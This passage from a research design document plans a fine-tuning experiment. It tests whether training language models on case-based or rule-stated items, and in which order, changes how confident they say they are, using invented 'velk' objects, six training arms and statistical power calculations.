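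Suppose a "velk" is large or small, red or green, round or square, and clay or glass, which gives 16 kinds of velk. One feature, here colour, decides whether a velk goes to the north shed or the south shed. The team writes 200 rules like this, each with its own invented object. Training uses eight of the 16 kinds, chosen so that each adjective describes four of them, and testing uses the other eight.

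An inductive item looks like this:

> A large red round clay velk went to the north shed. A small green round clay velk went to the south shed. A large red square glass velk went to the north shed. The keeper of the two sheds wrote down each velk in the morning book. A small green square glass velk will go to the south shed.

The matching deductive item replaces only the fourth sentence:

> Red velks go to the north shed and green velks to the south shed.

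Both versions contain the same cases and end in the same confident wording. The sentence about the keeper has the same number of words as the rule but contains no useful information. The team should also check that the two have about the same number of tokens. O'Brien and colleagues similarly built their deductive prompts by adding the rule to the examples. However, a model could learn from the cases in the deductive items too, which may make the two kinds of training more alike than they would be with bare rules.

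The three cases fit two simple rules, one about colour and one about size. Both rules predict that the last velk goes south, so the confident ending is justified even without the stated rule. Other items about velks pair colour with shape or material, and only the colour rule fits all the items.

Matched wording also makes the inductive and deductive items sound equally confident, so the experiment can't test whether a model copies the tone of the last block it was trained on. To test that, the team could add a version in which the deductive items end with "I am 95% sure" and the inductive ones with "I am 70% sure".

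### The six arms

Each block has 4,000 items, 20 for every rule. At 16 items per step, that is 250 steps per block and 500 in total.

| Arm | First block | Second block | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | None | Confidence before training, and any clues in the wording |
| Inductive only | Inductive | Inductive | The effect of cases without stated rules |
| Deductive only | Deductive | Deductive | The effect of stated rules |
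| Inductive then deductive | Inductive | Deductive | Order, compared with the next arm |
| Deductive then inductive | Deductive | Inductive | Order, compared with the previous arm |
| Interleaved | Both kinds | Both kinds | The same items without separate blocks |

The last three arms must use the same 8,000 items. For each run, the team randomly splits the sets of cases into two halves and writes one half as inductive items and the other as deductive items. Arms with only one kind of item use all the cases in that form.

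The number of different examples can have its own effect, so repeating 4,000 items in the single-kind arms would be simpler but could skew the comparison. *Confident in a Confidence Score* compared training sets of 100 to 2,000 examples, using signals based on token probability and consistency. Set size made a significant difference in 31 of 216 settings when the models trained for the same number of epochs, and in 13 when they trained for the same number of steps.

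Each arm should be one continuous training run, because restarting the optimiser between blocks would change more than the data order. The team should test the final checkpoint rather than the one with the lowest validation loss, which might come from the middle of a block.

### Why the learning rate matters

When the learning rate falls to zero along a cosine curve, the first half of training gets 82% of the total:

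share of the first half = (1/4 + 1/(2π)) / (1/2) ≈ 0.82

The first block therefore has more than four times as much opportunity to change the model as the second. The falling learning rate makes the first block more likely to have the larger effect, though later training can still overwrite earlier training. If an experiment used only this schedule, researchers could mistake the effect of the learning rate for an effect of rules or cases.

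Studies of earlier training stages show that the learning rate schedule can change the effect of data order. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on text sorted from low to high quality. Sorting clearly beat shuffling at a constant learning rate, but the advantage shrank when the rate fell. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) examined mid-training, a stage that adds selected data after most of pre-training. When the learning rate fell throughout, mixing the selected data in earlier gave a lower final loss than saving it all for the end, but saving it for the end was better when the rate was constant. Both studies measured loss or accuracy, not confidence.

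The main comparison should therefore use a constant learning rate. The team can then repeat the two ordered arms with a cosine schedule, which is closer to common practice. Setting the constant rate at half the cosine schedule's peak gives both schedules the same total learning rate over training. Weight decay and batch size should also stay fixed, because *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) found that they help determine which part of the training data the final model fits best.

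A constant learning rate normally leaves more random variation at the end of training than a falling one. Averaging the last few saved copies of the model gave Luo and colleagues a similar benefit to lowering the rate. If the team does this, all the copies should come from the end of the second block.

### What to test

The team tests every model before training, after the first block and at the end, with 1,000 questions of each kind.

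| Questions | Example | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Seen rules, seen cases | Which shed will a large red round clay velk go to? | Memory |
| Seen rules, new cases | Which shed will a small red square glass velk go to? | Whether the model learned the rule |
| New rules | Three cases about an unfamiliar object, then one on which the remaining rules agree | Inference from cases |
| Unsettled questions | The same three cases, then one on which the remaining rules disagree | Whether confidence falls when the evidence runs out |

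Changing one adjective turns a new-rule question into an unsettled one. After the three cases in the sample item, a small green square glass velk goes south under either rule. A small red one goes north if the rule depends on colour and south if it depends on size, so the right confidence in either answer is 50%. Each new rule should come with new object names. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026) took a similar precaution with an invented word-order rule, using 5,000 words for the training sentences and a different 5,000 for the test.

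The unsettled questions are the most useful for comparing the arms. On average, no model can get more than half of them right, so a difference in overconfidence must come from stated confidence rather than accuracy.

The test should require the model to choose a shed and then rate its answer, with no option to reply "unknown". In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) retrained a model with only the random seed changed, and the share of true statements it recognised as true fell from 84.7% to 17.3% because it had started to answer "unknown" instead. A shift like that could be mistaken for greater caution caused by the data order.

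### Predictions to write down first

The main result should be the difference in stated confidence on unsettled questions between the two ordered arms when both are trained at a constant learning rate. The team should publish this choice of main result and its predictions before training.

If recency is the main influence, each ordered arm will finish close to the single-kind arm that matches its last block. If the model instead resembles people who learned the rules first and did not notice what they still had to infer, the deductive-then-inductive arm will be the most confident. The invented figures below show average stated confidence on unsettled questions under three explanations.

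| Explanation | Inductive only | Deductive only | Inductive then deductive | Deductive then inductive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last block counts most | 65% | 80% | 78% | 67% |
| The first block counts most | 65% | 80% | 67% | 78% |
| Unawareness of what must be inferred | 65% | 80% | 70% | 88% |

The second row is needed because higher confidence in the deductive-then-inductive arm would not be enough to show unawareness. It could also come from a lasting influence of the first block. That influence alone should not raise confidence above the deductive-only arm's 80%, but a model that treated the later cases as further practice with known rules might go higher. This test is stricter than the one in the human study, which compared only the two orders.

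The other questions provide a second check. Recency should affect all four kinds of question, and its effect should weaken or reverse under the cosine learning-rate schedule. Unawareness should raise confidence mainly on unsettled questions, with little effect on seen rules, under both schedules.

The four trained arms with separate blocks also allow the team to measure the influence of each block. If C is mean confidence, and the letters give the order of inductive (I) and deductive (D) blocks:

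effect of a deductive last block = (C(ID) + C(DD) − C(II) − C(DI)) / 2

effect of a deductive first block = (C(DI) + C(DD) − C(II) − C(ID)) / 2

In the first row of the table, these are 13 and 2 points, and the 11-point gap between them is the difference between the two ordered arms. If the single-kind arms are equally confident, the experiment can't test recency, because we couldn't tell from a model's confidence which block it resembled.

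### How many questions

For n questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two arms is:

margin = 1.96 × s × √(2(1 − r) / n)

Here s is the standard deviation across questions of confidence minus outcome, and r is the correlation between the two arms' results on the same questions. With s = 0.45 and n = 1,000, the margin is 3.9 points if r is 0 and 2.8 points if r is 0.5.

The correlation may be lower than that. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a small, older model, five times on each of 13 tasks. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, two runs gave the same answer to only about 68% of questions. Their figures imply a correlation between runs of about 0.2 on COPA but 0.8 on BoolQ.

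Questions about the same rule are also not fully independent, because a model that has learned a rule wrongly may miss all of them. With five questions per rule and a correlation of 0.25 among them, 1,000 questions give as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 4 × 0.25) = 500 independent ones. The design uses 200 rules rather than 20 to limit this loss.

On unsettled questions, the spread is smaller because the right confidence is always 50%. If the stated figures have a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error for 1,000 unrelated questions is 1.3 points. Variation between training runs would then probably be the larger problem.

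### How many training runs

Two runs of the same training recipe can produce different models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one model three times, changing only the seed, and its accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, but with only three runs, the true value could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7.

Two other studies found much less variation. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports standard deviations in accuracy of 0.1 and 1.6 points for its two training methods, and *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) reports about 0.3 to 0.8. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the standard deviation ranged from below 0.1 to 18.2 points, depending on the task. The task with the highest had a mean accuracy of 69.6%. Three runs at about 84% and two at about 47% would give roughly that mean and standard deviation,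 so some runs may have failed to learn the task at all.

None of these figures is for stated confidence, so the spread in this experiment is unknown. The table shows the 95% margin, in points, for three possible spreads. The margins include the added uncertainty from estimating the spread from the team's own runs.

| Runs per arm | Spread of 1 point | Spread of 3 points | Spread of 4.4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
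| 3 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| 15 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 3.3 |

With a spread of 3 points and five runs per arm, the margin from training is 4.4 points. Combining this with the 2.8 points from the questions gives a total margin of √(4.4² + 2.8²) ≈ 5.2 points. Using four times as many questions would reduce the total to 4.6, while doubling the runs instead would reduce it to 4.0.

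A real effect as large as the margin would reach significance only about half the time. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for a 90% chance of detecting a difference Δ when the spread between runs is σ:

runs per arm = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

Detecting a five-point difference when the spread is three points takes eight runs per arm, or about nine after allowing for the spread being an estimate. The team could start with five per arm, calculate the spread within each arm without comparing the arms, and then decide how many more runs it needs.

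Using the same seeds in every arm may not make the comparison more precise. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared two training methods on 15 shared seeds and found that pairing the runs by seed widened the margin of error, because the two methods' results were negatively correlated. In *AQLoRA* (2026), three runs with the same seed varied as much as six runs with different seeds, because the training software was not fully repeatable.

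The experiment needs a manageable amount of compute. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model at a constant learning rate in about 30 minutes on four consumer graphics cards. At that speed, all the training would take less than 18 hours, plus time for testing. This covers five runs of each of the five trained arms and five more runs of each of the two ordered arms with a cosine learning-rate schedule.

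### How the experiment could go wrong

- The arms may differ in accuracy, which can change overconfidence by itself. The team should report confidence and accuracy separately and give the most weight to the unsettled questions.
- The model may not learn the rules. Accuracy on new cases will stay near 50%, and a comparison of orders will then reveal little about rules and cases. This is a real risk, because O'Brien and colleagues found that training on inductive examples often failed to improve results on new problems. Reversing the sign of a result was the clear exception, with a gain of 55 points, so simple rules are a sensible choice. A pilot run should come first.
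- The wording may give away the answers. The untrained model will then score above 50% on questions about velks, which it has never met.
- The stated figures may pile up at one value. Before training, 97.7% of the figures from the model that Cacioli tested were at the top of the scale, which leaves almost no room for an increase. A chart of the figures will show this. The team can choose another model or, as a separate signal, weight the possible figures by their token probabilities.
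- The last block may set the answer format. In *A helps B while B hurts A*, a model that had just trained on wordy sources wrote answers that were too long for a task whose answers averaged 1.4 words. Here both kinds of item end in the same sentence, but the team should still count unusable replies in every arm. The seed alone can change that count, since the share of replies without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41% in the three runs by Kirouane and Petrocheilos.
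- A few bad runs may create the whole difference. The team should plot every run and repeat the comparison without the highest and lowest fifth in each arm. When *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* did this, 76% to 95% of each gap remained, so the typical run really was worse.
- Someone may mistake one run for an effect. *Statistical Properties of the King Wen Sequence* (2026) tried five data orders and reports one gain of 0.044 as just outside the noise of 0.043. That figure matches the difference between two learning-rate schedules for the same order. Compared with the ordinary order at the same constant rate, the gain was only 0.009, and it came from a single run.
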